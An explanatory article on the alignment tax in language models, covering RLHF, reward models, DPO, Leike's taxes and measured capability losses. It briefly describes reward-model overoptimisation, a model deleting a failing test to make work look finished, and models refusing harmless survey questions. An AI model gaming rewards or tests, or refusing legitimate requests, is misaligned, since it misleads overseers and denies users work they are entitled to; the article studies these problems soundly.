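# The alignment tax in language models and the cost of feedback

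## How language models are trained on feedback

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train a neural network on an enormous body of text, then adjust it until it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. This second phase, post-training, includes most of the work called alignment, which brings a model's behaviour into line with what its users and makers want. Alignment takes staff, computing and time, and it can make the model worse at some tasks. Researchers call the added resources and lost performance the alignment tax. Much of the labour goes into feedback, the judgements of the model's answers that people or AI systems make for use in training.

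### From predicting text to answering

In pretraining, the network processes text such as web pages, program code and mathematics, and predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word. The training algorithm then changes the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) on 45 trillion tokens. Nobody has to judge answers at this stage, and the main expense is computing.

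The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, explains that a base model continues a text where a user would want a reply. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) picked an example to illustrate this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more story assignments, none of them about a frog. Lists of writing exercises do look like that, so the output was a reasonable prediction of how the text would continue, but it was useless to someone who wanted a story.

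The same OpenAI team made InstructGPT from GPT-3. Developers have changed their methods a good deal since 2022, but InstructGPT's three training steps are still a good introduction to the subject, and the team published its numbers. A prompt is the text a user types in, and one of the team's samples is "Write a story about a wise frog." The team used a prompt like this differently depending on which of three datasets it was in.

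| Step | Training prompts | Source of the prompts | What people add | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | contractors 11,295, customers 1,430 | an example answer | writing time |
| Reward model | 33,207 | contractors 6,623, customers 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers | reading and ranking time |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | customers only | nothing | computing |

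OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI to provide the feedback. To pass a screening test, candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, and write careful replies to delicate prompts. The researchers also wrote detailed instructions and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room, so the labelling budget has to cover more than the hours spent labelling.

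If the frog prompt goes into the first dataset, a contractor writes the story, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate it. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text is now a prompt followed by a good answer. After enough examples, the model answers prompts instead of continuing them. Contractors did somewhat less writing than the figure of 12,725 suggests, because for some tasks they wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers built several training items from it by showing different examples each time. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens, or perhaps thirty words, on contractor-written prompts.

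### Preference labels and the reward model

In the second step, contractors judge stories, which is quicker than writing them. The model, usually the fine-tuned one, produces between four and nine frog stories. A contractor scores each from 1 to 7, answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it misses the instruction or contains violence, and then ranks them all from best to worst, with ties allowed. For the training data, OpenAI told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness.

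Each ranking breaks up into preference labels, each recording which of two answers to the same prompt the contractor judged better. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped ties.

Ranking nine stories in one sitting yields 36 labels, but they are not independent evidence. They all come from one person looking at one prompt, so if that person misread the prompt or dislikes long stories, the error affects the whole set. Some labels also follow from others. Once story A has beaten B and B has beaten C, the label "A beats C" adds nothing. Thirty-six independent verdicts could come out in about 69 billion ways, but nine stories have only 362,880 possible orders.

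When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one pool, each story could turn up in as many as eight separate updates, and the network overfitted (it learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern) within a single pass over the data. They then kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a single update. This stopped the overfitting and reduced computation, because the network had to process each story only once. The number of prompts behind the pairs therefore matters when comparing the size of two preference datasets, as does the number of people who looked at each pair. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each judged by only one person, to save money.

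The network in question is the reward model. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. OpenAI built it from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights, far smaller than the largest InstructGPT at 175 billion, and replaced the final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a score. The contractors' rankings do not say what the score of any story should be. The reward model has to work that out from the pairs, by way of a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

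P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two stories with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the story with the higher reward about a 73% chance, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. During training, the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the contractor's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model put the winning story ahead by one point and 1.31 if it put that story behind by one point, and the larger loss moves the two rewards more strongly. The formula depends only on the gap between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change any prediction. The team set the zero point by shifting all rewards until the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

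Developers pay contractors to judge a limited set of answers. A reward model trained on those judgements can then score any number of new answers, with some error, for only the cost of computing.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

If the frog prompt is in the third dataset, no contractor sees it. The model writes a story, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model's weights so that stories that scored better than expected become more probable and the others less so. Training the reward model and then using it in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The expense of the PPO step is computing, and the step is awkward to run because the model has to generate new answers throughout while three other networks run alongside it: the reward model, a network that estimates the expected score,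 and a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model.

The frozen copy is there for a penalty. The quantity that the training maximises is

reward − β × KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of its starting point, in this case the fine-tuned model. For each answer, the algorithm takes the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the new model and its probability under the old one. The average of that logarithm over the new model's answers is the KL divergence. Training multiplies each answer's logarithm by a coefficient, β, and subtracts the result from the answer's reward. OpenAI set β to 0.02. Suppose the new model gives every token of a 100-token story 1.65 times the probability that the old model gave it. The natural logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5, so the total over 100 tokens is 50, and the penalty is 0.02 × 50,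 or one point. The story must score one point higher to make up for this penalty, a gap that corresponds to a 73% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the contractors' judgements. It learned mostly from the fine-tuned model's answers, and text very different from those answers can get a high score by accident. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it tends to find such text. The score then keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. The KL penalty keeps the model close to the sort of text for which the scores are still informative. For the final version of InstructGPT, the team also mixed ordinary pretraining text into this step, because training without it had lowered performance on some standard benchmarks.

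A developer can then collect new rankings of the improved model's answers, train a new reward model and use it to train the language model again. The InstructGPT team did a little of this. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), commercial developers rarely stop at one pass and keep updating the preference data, reward models and safety policies. Labelling therefore tends to be a recurring cost.

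### Alternatives to the reward model and the contractor

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. Each training item consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. DPO scores each answer using the language model's own probabilities instead of a learned reward. The score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under the starting model. The developer puts the scores of the two answers into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model itself until the formula predicts the labels. Including the starting model in the score restrains training much as the KL penalty does. DPO saves computing and engineering work, but people or models still have to supply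 the preference labels. The number of labels can be modest. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026), for example, went through one pass of a length-adjusted DPO with about 18,000 pairs.

The rejected answers in preference data matter for training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a test in which fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers alone lowered its scores on every task in the evaluation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on the same data, with the rejected answers included, raised performance.

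With AI feedback, a language model picks the better answer, and the developer pays for computing or for access to that model instead of for contractors' hours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes such labels as scalable but liable to carry over the judging model's biases. They are common in practice. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's preference data included 125,000 pairs for which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the winning and losing answers from a pool of 23 open models, and another 125,000 pairs that came from a simple heuristic.

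A program can check a model's answers on some tasks, though not on tasks like story writing, which have no answer key. It compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code, and the result serves as the reward. This needs no preference labels but shifts the expense to producing good problems and reliable checks. DeepSeek put nearly all its post-training effort for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* into that work, using automated pipelines that generate tasks, build the software environments for them, and filter out the faulty ones. The company attributes essentially all of the gains to this effort rather than to a new algorithm.

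### What current models still use

Most of the steps used in 2022 are still used, but in different proportions. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a full training recipe from Amazon. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning on 9.01 million examples, around 700 times as many as InstructGPT had, using 512 graphics processors. All the examples come from public datasets, several of which contain answers that other language models wrote, and Amazon commissioned no new human labels. Six stages of reinforcement learning follow, starting with checkable rewards for mathematics and code and ending with RLHF. The team put RLHF last because a learned preference score for open-ended writing is the easiest reward to game, and the model spends less time optimising against it this way. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on a creative writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%.

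Other recent reports describe similar sequences. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), from Meta, lists supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of human and machine-written data, then on-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning that combines reward models, including RLHF, with automatic checks. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes answers and is trained to match a larger model's probabilities for each token. DeepSeek uses the same method after reinforcement learning. DPO is still in use. In tests on a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards gave the best overall results. Anthropic publishes less detail about its methods, but its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training material.

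Some developers have begun to drop the separate reward model. For tasks that a program cannot check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system in which the language model itself grades answers against written criteria. Reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this took only a minimal set of human annotations, whereas a conventional reward model would have needed many.

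## What counts as an alignment tax

Post-training usually relies on the same staff, data and computers to make a model both more useful and safer, so it is hard to tell which of its costs are costs of alignment. Researchers have defined those costs differently. One can find a loss and another a gain in the same model, depending on what they compare it with.

### Origin of the term

The idea of an alignment tax predates the term. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that aligning an advanced AI takes longer because it needs extra code and testing, and because developers can't always take the fastest approach. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the word "tax" in a talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, on 29 August 2019. According to Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, this is the first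 recorded use, and Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano was discussing a possible tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its operator wants and making it competent. He described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

Christiano's overview slide, reproduced in the post *AI alignment landscape*, splits the problem of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects on society. The tax appears only under alignment. On this view, the tax includes the work of stopping a model from deleting a failing test to make the job look finished, because that is an alignment problem. It excludes the work of making the model a better programmer, because a model that tries to fix a bug and fails lacks competence.

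Many people now use a broader definition from the community wiki of the forum LessWrong. The wiki's page *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one, including developer time, computing and lost performance. The tax could range from zero, which would leave no reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a total loss of performance, which would leave only a choice between an unaligned system and none. According to the page, the actual tax is expected to fall between these extremes.

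In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) applied the term to experiments on language models. The Anthropic team wrote a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and compared test scores with and without the prompt before each question. The prompt lowered the coding scores of small models and raised those of the two largest, so the team headed its results "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". But a prompt is about the lightest intervention there is, and the team warned that more intensive ones might still impose a tax.

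### Leike's three taxes

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Jan Leike, 2022) draws on OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT to divide alignment taxes into performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes.

A more aligned model has a performance tax on a capability if it scores lower on that capability than the unaligned pretrained model. The definition applies to one capability at a time, so a model can have a tax on translation but none on coding. InstructGPT at first scored lower on question answering and translation benchmarks, and adding pretraining text to its training recovered most of the loss.

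Development taxes are the effort and expense of aligning the model: writing the software for RLHF, hiring and managing labellers, compute, and researchers' time. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the size of the model. Alignment work that costs 10% as much as pretraining one model would cost only 1% as much as pretraining a model that is ten times as expensive. Leike thought the effort would in practice grow too, because an expensive model justifies a larger alignment team.

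Post-training has grown a great deal since that guess, as Amazon's recipe shows, and much of the growth is in mathematics and coding, which Christiano would call competence. The 5–20% figure describes one early project and is a poor estimate for a current model.

The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. The steps, from collecting prompts to the final human evaluation, happen in sequence, and each needs some debugging. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, the company could produce a pretty good model within three months because it could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect these savings to last. Once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need AI assistance to judge it, and the infrastructure for that was still being built.

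A developer can often reduce one of these taxes by increasing another. Hiring twice as many labellers raises the development tax but shortens the delay. Releasing the model early avoids delay but may leave a performance tax that a few more weeks of work would have removed.

### Lost performance as extra computing

It isn't obvious how much a three-point drop on a benchmark matters, so Leike proposed converting the drop into extra compute. The alignment tax is T% if the aligned model needs T% more compute at run time to match the unaligned model's score.

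One way to spend the extra computing is to draw several answers and keep the best. A model that always has to draw two answers where the unaligned model needed one uses twice the computing, so its tax is 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs four answers on 10% of tasks. Leike calculates its tax as 4 × 10% = 40%, but this counts all four answers, whereas the first example counted only the extra one. Over 100 tasks, this model writes 90 single answers and ten sets of four, or 130 answers instead of 100, so the tax is 30% if only the extra answers count.

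Losses of different sizes can convert to the same tax. Suppose the unaligned model solves 75% of a set of coding tasks, the aligned model solves 50%, and a program can test the answers. If attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard, two attempts by the aligned model both fail 25% of the time, so drawing two answers per task brings it back to 75%, for a tax of 100%. A fall from 99% to 90% also gives a tax of 100%, because two attempts at 90% succeed 99% of the time. In practice, attempts at the same task tend to fail together, so more are needed, and the method works only if something can pick out the better answer. If the model has completely lost an ability, no number of attempts is enough and the tax has no finite value.

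### The choice of baseline

Measuring the tax requires an unaligned model for comparison, and the result depends on which one is chosen. In an invented example, the raw pretrained model scores 40 on a test. A helpful-only model, which has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, scores 70. The finished model scores 67, and a competitor's less restricted product scores 72. The tax is then −27 points compared with the pretrained model, 3 compared with the helpful-only model, and 5 compared with the competitor's product.

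Leike's definition uses the pretrained model as the baseline, and Askell and colleagues wrote of "raw or unaligned models". This baseline is easy to get when the developer publishes its base model, but comparing against it combines all the effects of post-training. Leike acknowledged that for most uses the tax relative to a base model is strongly negative. On prompts from OpenAI's own customers, people preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

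A helpful-only model is the better baseline for measuring how much harmlessness training reduces performance, since it differs from the harmless model only in that part of the training. Using it requires training a second model. A competitor's product is the baseline that matters commercially, but it also differs in data, size and price, so a gap in scores is weak evidence of alignment's effect.

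Published studies do not always keep to one baseline. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as the pretrained model's score minus the safety-trained model's score. Their experiments, however, start from instruction-trained versions of Llama and Qwen. They measure the drop in score from adding 10,000 examples of safety data to a finished assistant, which could be quite different from the drop in their definition. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same kind of model, and its tax includes abilities lost during helpfulness training as well as during harmlessness training.

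Studies differ as much in what they measure as in what they compare. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) treats the tax as a loss of variety in a model's answers. Ten answers to the same question from a base version of Qwen3-14B fell on average into 9.3 groups of similar wording, while ten from the instruction-trained version fell into 3.6. Whether this is a loss depends on the task. Less variety is worse for someone who wants ten story ideas, or for a developer who uses disagreement between answers as a sign that the model is unsure, but someone who asks for a date is probably happy to get the same one every time. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that studies in this area capture different aspects of the trade-off, and recommends measuring safety, user preference and task performance together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

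### Whether a refusal is a loss

Askell and colleagues define an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless, and a harmless AI politely refuses to help build a bomb. On that definition, the refusal is an intended result of alignment, so it would be odd to count it as a tax. Leike does, however, count refusing a legitimate request as a performance tax. In practice, training a model to refuse harmful requests tends to make it refuse some legitimate ones too.

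In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) based their measure entirely on these refusals. They asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine questions covered subjects that safety training often targets, such as gender equality and religious tolerance, and 47 covered harmless subjects, such as the importance of family. Instruction-trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Zahraei and colleagues call the difference, 11.5 percentage points, the safety tax. Elsewhere the term usually means the ability that a model loses through safety training. Their figure compares two sets of questions put to the same models, so it doesn't require an unaligned baseline.

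The study also has some evidence that models retain knowledge when they refuse to answer. In a 32-billion-weight OLMo model, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 35.7% over three stages of training, while the answers it still gave matched the survey results slightly better by the end. When models refused, the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers matched the survey data slightly better (0.718, where 1 is a perfect match) than the answers they gave freely (0.690). This gap is small and comes from two different sets of prompts, so I wouldn't rely on it alone.

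A refusal is a loss to the user whether or not the model still has the knowledge, but the difference matters to the developer. If the model has kept the knowledge, the developer needs to make it refuse less often, not teach it the subject again. Good alignment also does not seem to require high refusal rates, since GPT-5 had almost no excess refusals in this test and gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive questions.

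### Helpfulness and the negative tax

If alignment includes helpfulness, as Askell and colleagues define it, then training a model to be helpful can raise its score on useful tasks and make the tax negative. Leike allowed for negative taxes, noting that alignment training sometimes improves benchmark results. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* builds a strategy on this possibility. It calls an approach a "windfall" if it serves the long-term public good and also brings a company short-term benefits. Companies choose among the taxes and windfalls they know of, so the post recommends finding more windfalls and telling companies about them.

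RLHF is the standard example. It makes a model's answers less toxic, and the leading developers all adopted it, largely because customers prefer the result. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* also cites ten papers as evidence that alignment research techniques can make models more competent. Judging by its title, one of them, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, is about reducing a loss, which is a weaker result than producing a gain.

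One objection is that the gain from RLHF comes from the choice of baseline. RLHF makes a model more useful than a base model that answers a request for a story with more story assignments. But harmlessness training may still make a model less useful than one trained only to be helpful, and a company that cared only about sales could keep the helpfulness training and skip the harmlessness training.

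A related reply is that developers' measures of helpfulness mostly capture capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined a dozen ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely tests of human preference correlated with that score. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions graded by a language model, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. Tests designed to measure capability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. People prefer more capable assistants, so a company can raise its "alignment" score by training a larger model.

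Defenders of the distinction answer that capability is what a system can do and alignment is how well people can direct it, and that a system could have one without the other in a situation unlike its training data. Ren and colleagues accept that such cases may exist and point out that current preference benchmarks do not capture them. But their correlations are across different models. A larger model may both know more and follow instructions better, so the correlations do not measure the effect of preference training on any single model.

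The tax on a single technique also differs from the tax on a fully aligned system. Suppose nine safety measures pay for themselves and a tenth is expensive. Every developer will adopt the nine, so the aligned system still costs more than the unaligned one by the price of the tenth. Even a measure that improves the product has a cost if the same money would have improved it more elsewhere. The evidence supports the claim that some alignment training makes a base model much more useful, but that does not imply that a fully aligned system would be as cheap as an unaligned one.

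### A geometric definition

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, defines the tax mathematically in a way that allows for both losses and gains. Each layer of a language model represents the text as a list of d numbers, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. Alignment training shifts the point. The safety gain is how far the point moves along the safety direction, and the change in a capability is how far it moves along that capability's direction.

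Two quantities then determine the trade-off. The angle between the two directions is α, and B is the greatest total shift that training allows, a stand-in for the KL penalty. If C is the change in capability, the largest possible safety gain is

C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²)

With B = 1 and α = 120 degrees, the directions partly oppose each other. The cosine is −0.5 and the sine is about 0.87.

| Change in capability | Largest safety gain |
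|---|---|
| −0.50 | 1.00 |
| −0.25 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.87 |
| +0.50 | 0.50 |
| +1.00 | −0.50 |

Training purely for safety gives the maximum safety gain of 1 and lowers capability by 0.5. Holding capability fixed still gives a safety gain of 0.87. Giving up the first 0.25 of capability adds about 0.10 of safety, and giving up the next 0.25 adds only 0.04. Even with directions this much opposed, one possible shift improves both by 0.5.

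Young's tax rate is the squared projection of the safety direction onto the capability directions. For a single capability, it is cos² α, which is 0.25 in the example. The safety gain available without losing capability is B√(1 − rate), and √0.75 gives the 0.87 in the table. With several capabilities, Young projects onto the space they span. Each capability also has its own rate, which would explain why the same training might hurt mathematics but not translation.

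Squaring hides the sign. At 60 degrees the rate is also 0.25, but there the shift that maximises safety raises capability by 0.5. A rate of 1 can mean full conflict, at 180 degrees, or full agreement, at 0 degrees. Young says that at a rate of 1 any safety gain requires a loss of capability, and calls the trade-off at 0 degrees unavoidable. But under Young's formula, capability rises as much as safety at 0 degrees. Anyone who uses the rate to predict a loss therefore also needs the angle.

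The theory also divides the rate into a reducible and an irreducible part. The reducible part arises because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so unrelated directions overlap slightly by chance. In d dimensions, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/d. A hundred unrelated capabilities would add about 100/4,096, or 0.024, to the rate in a model with 4,096 dimensions, and half that in a model with twice as many. The reducible part shrinks as models grow, unless the number of capabilities grows just as fast.

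The irreducible part comes from the tasks themselves. Persuading a reader and manipulating one both require a model of what the reader believes and which framing will influence them. Knowledge of chemistry overlaps with knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds. If the overlap is in the subject matter, a larger model will have it too. Young proposes testing this by measuring the rate for each task across a family of models of different sizes to see whether it falls towards zero or levels off.

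Nobody has yet reported that test. Young lists several earlier findings that fit the theory but concedes that they are not evidence for it, since they would also fit any model with a smooth range between full conflict and independence. If models encode safety or capability in a more complex way than as single directions, the formula is at best an approximation for small changes. It describes average behaviour and leaves out deliberate attacks. It also takes the safety direction as given, so a developer who has chosen the wrong one could have a very low alignment tax but gain very little safety.

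Sun and colleagues tested a similar idea in practice, but on changes to the model's weights instead of its internal representations. Their method removes from each safety update the part that would interfere with a sample of general tasks. With DPO on a Llama model, an instruction-following score fell from 67 to 64 with the method and to 41 without it. A score for resisting harmful requests rose from 57 to 86 with the method and to 98 without it. Protecting capability therefore reduced the safety gain, as would be expected if the two directions partly conflict, but they did not measure Young's angles.

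### Why the size of the tax matters

Suppose several companies have equally good pretrained models and one aligns its model more thoroughly, losing some coding ability. Customers who care about coding have a reason to leave. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to another. The InstructGPT team similarly wanted to avoid a tax because it encourages people to use models that are more capable but less aligned.

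Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with safety restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and spread more widely. As Leike noted, the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not be the reason.

An alignment tax would still be a problem without competition, because customers pay less for a weaker model, high development costs discourage investment, and each month of delay loses the revenue that an unaligned model could have earned. Ease of implementation also matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text about AI behaviour to the pretraining data, presents its method's lack of need for a new algorithm as an advantage, because developers are more likely to adopt techniques that are simple to implement and do little harm to general ability.

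According to the LessWrong wiki, Christiano distinguished two responses to the alignment tax. Companies and governments can become willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it until developers are willing to accept what remains. A binding industry-wide standard is an example of the first, since it keeps companies that accept the tax from losing customers to rivals that don't.

Leike thought a large performance tax would be tolerable for one use of AI, automated alignment research, in which AI systems work to make later systems safe. These systems don't compete for customers, so the tax matters only if it makes the total cost unaffordable. If each new generation of models needs alignment research that would cost 1% of the model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax adds another 10%, for a total of 11%. (The tax here is only the extra cost, the reading that gives 30% in the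 earlier example.) The calculation fails if the performance tax is much higher for each generation than for the last, because the taxes then compound.

If researchers instead have to find a single solution that works for all later systems, humanity only needs to raise enough money for it in time. A tax of ten or even a hundred times may then be acceptable, unless the untaxed cost is already close to the most humanity could raise. Delay is harder to accept in either case. If alignment research falls behind AI capabilities, the only option left is to slow or pause development, which Leike considered a very difficult coordination problem.

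## How much capability alignment training removes

Leike worried that a 10% performance tax could drive customers away, so its actual size matters. Published measurements range from a loss of 31 percentage points in reasoning accuracy to modest gains. Much of that range comes from differences in the training recipe, tests and baseline, so a figure is hard to interpret without those details.

### InstructGPT and pretraining text

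OpenAI compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on four standard language tests. SQuAD consists of questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer. DROP questions also require counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. The last test is translation from French to English. The scores below are for the 175-billion-weight models, with no worked examples in the prompt. HellaSwag scores are percentages of correct answers, and the others measure how much the model's text overlaps with a reference answer.

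| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The SFT model in the table was trained for more passes over the contractors' examples than the model that RLHF started from, so the columns don't show strictly successive stages of training.

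RLHF without pretraining text lowered scores by about 21 points on SQuAD and 15 on translation, but only 4 on HellaSwag. It raised accuracy from 56% to 70% on a test of whether one statement follows from another. The alignment tax can therefore be large for one skill and negative for another.

Most of the DROP loss appeared with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, and some of it may come from the format of the answers. The reference answers are short, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points even when it is right. Adding four example passages with questions and answers to the prompt closed the gap, with the SFT model scoring 35.9 and GPT-3 scoring 35.3. The RLHF model scored only 27.8 with the same examples, which looks more like a real loss of capability.

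OpenAI called the variant with pretraining text PPO-ptx. At each update, the algorithm computes one adjustment that raises the reward and another that improves the prediction of ordinary pretraining text, then adds the two. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote. PPO-ptx recovered about three quarters of the SQuAD loss and two thirds of the translation loss, and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. The DROP score barely changed, although with worked examples in the prompt it came within two points of GPT-3's.

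Contractors liked the answers about as much as before. But the pretraining text doubled the training time, so OpenAI in effect replaced part of a performance tax with a development tax. A stronger KL penalty would have been simpler, but when the team raised β to 2.0 on the 1.3-billion-weight model, a hundred times its usual value, the losses on DROP and SQuAD remained and the reward fell considerably.

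### Larger models and smaller losses

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, reported a more encouraging result a few weeks after OpenAI's. The team used RLHF to train models of many sizes, up to 52 billion weights, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared each with its own base model on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. The small models did worse on average than their base models, which the team called a severe alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion weights did better than their base models when the prompt contained only the question, and about as well when it also contained worked examples.

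RLHF improved the large models' results without examples but not with them, which suggests that it mainly helped them recognize what a question required, as worked examples also do. A coding experiment supports this interpretation. The team applied RLHF to models already fine-tuned on Python, using ordinary conversations that contained almost no code. Small models then solved fewer programming problems and the largest solved more, but the improvement was modest, and adding a couple of code examples to the base model's prompt worked slightly better.

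Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, which should reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. In the coding test, Bai and colleagues allowed their 52-billion-weight model up to 100 attempts per problem, using the best sampling settings for each number of attempts. The RLHF version solved more problems than the base version for every number of attempts. Less variety did not cancel the gain here, but the coding test does not measure whether the model's stories had become more alike.

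The finding about size warrants caution. Anthropic collected its feedback on answers from 52-billion-weight models, so the labels may have suited the large models better. The multiple-choice format also listed the options in the prompt, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones. And size alone evidently does not prevent a loss, since OpenAI's RLHF without pretraining text lowered scores at 175 billion weights, even on HellaSwag, a test on which Anthropic's large models gained.

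The threshold of about 10 billion weights does not carry over to current models either. Canale (2026) points out in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that the number of weights is an ambiguous measure of capability because it leaves out how much text a model was trained on. Most published comparisons by size also cover only two to five models from one family. A modern 8-billion-weight model has usually been trained on far more text than a model of that size in 2022, and might or might not behave like one of Anthropic's larger models.

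The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness seemed to be weaker in larger models. Reward models that Bai and colleagues trained only on helpfulness labels did worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and those trained only on harmlessness labels did worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. When the team trained on both kinds of label but gave the harmlessness labels ten times the weight, a reward model with 13 million weights became 7.4% less accurate on helpfulness, while one with 52 billion became only 1.5% less accurate. These results are for reward models, which judge answers, and not for the assistants trained on them, but an assistant trained on the smaller reward model would have learned from less accurate judgments of what users find helpful.

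### Reward gained and skills lost

The studies described so far compare a model before and after training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, also tracked the model during training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, on chat conversations and used the result as their baseline, so their comparison excludes any loss from learning to chat. Then they trained it further on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and they fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers.

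As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while common-sense accuracy rose and then fell. A developer could therefore have reported either a bonus or a tax on common sense from the same training run, depending on when they stopped. Any single figure for the tax depends on how far the developer pushed the reward.

Lin and colleagues tried several remedies, including early stopping and averaging the weights from before and after training. All of them preserved skills but gave up some reward. They also replayed pretraining text, much as OpenAI had. Even when the replayed text was four times as large as the RLHF data, it covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining corpus, and replay did worse than weight averaging on two of three benchmarks. PPO-ptx therefore looks like a partial remedy, at least for a small model. It also requires pretraining data, which many developers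 do not publish.

### Safety training of a reasoning model

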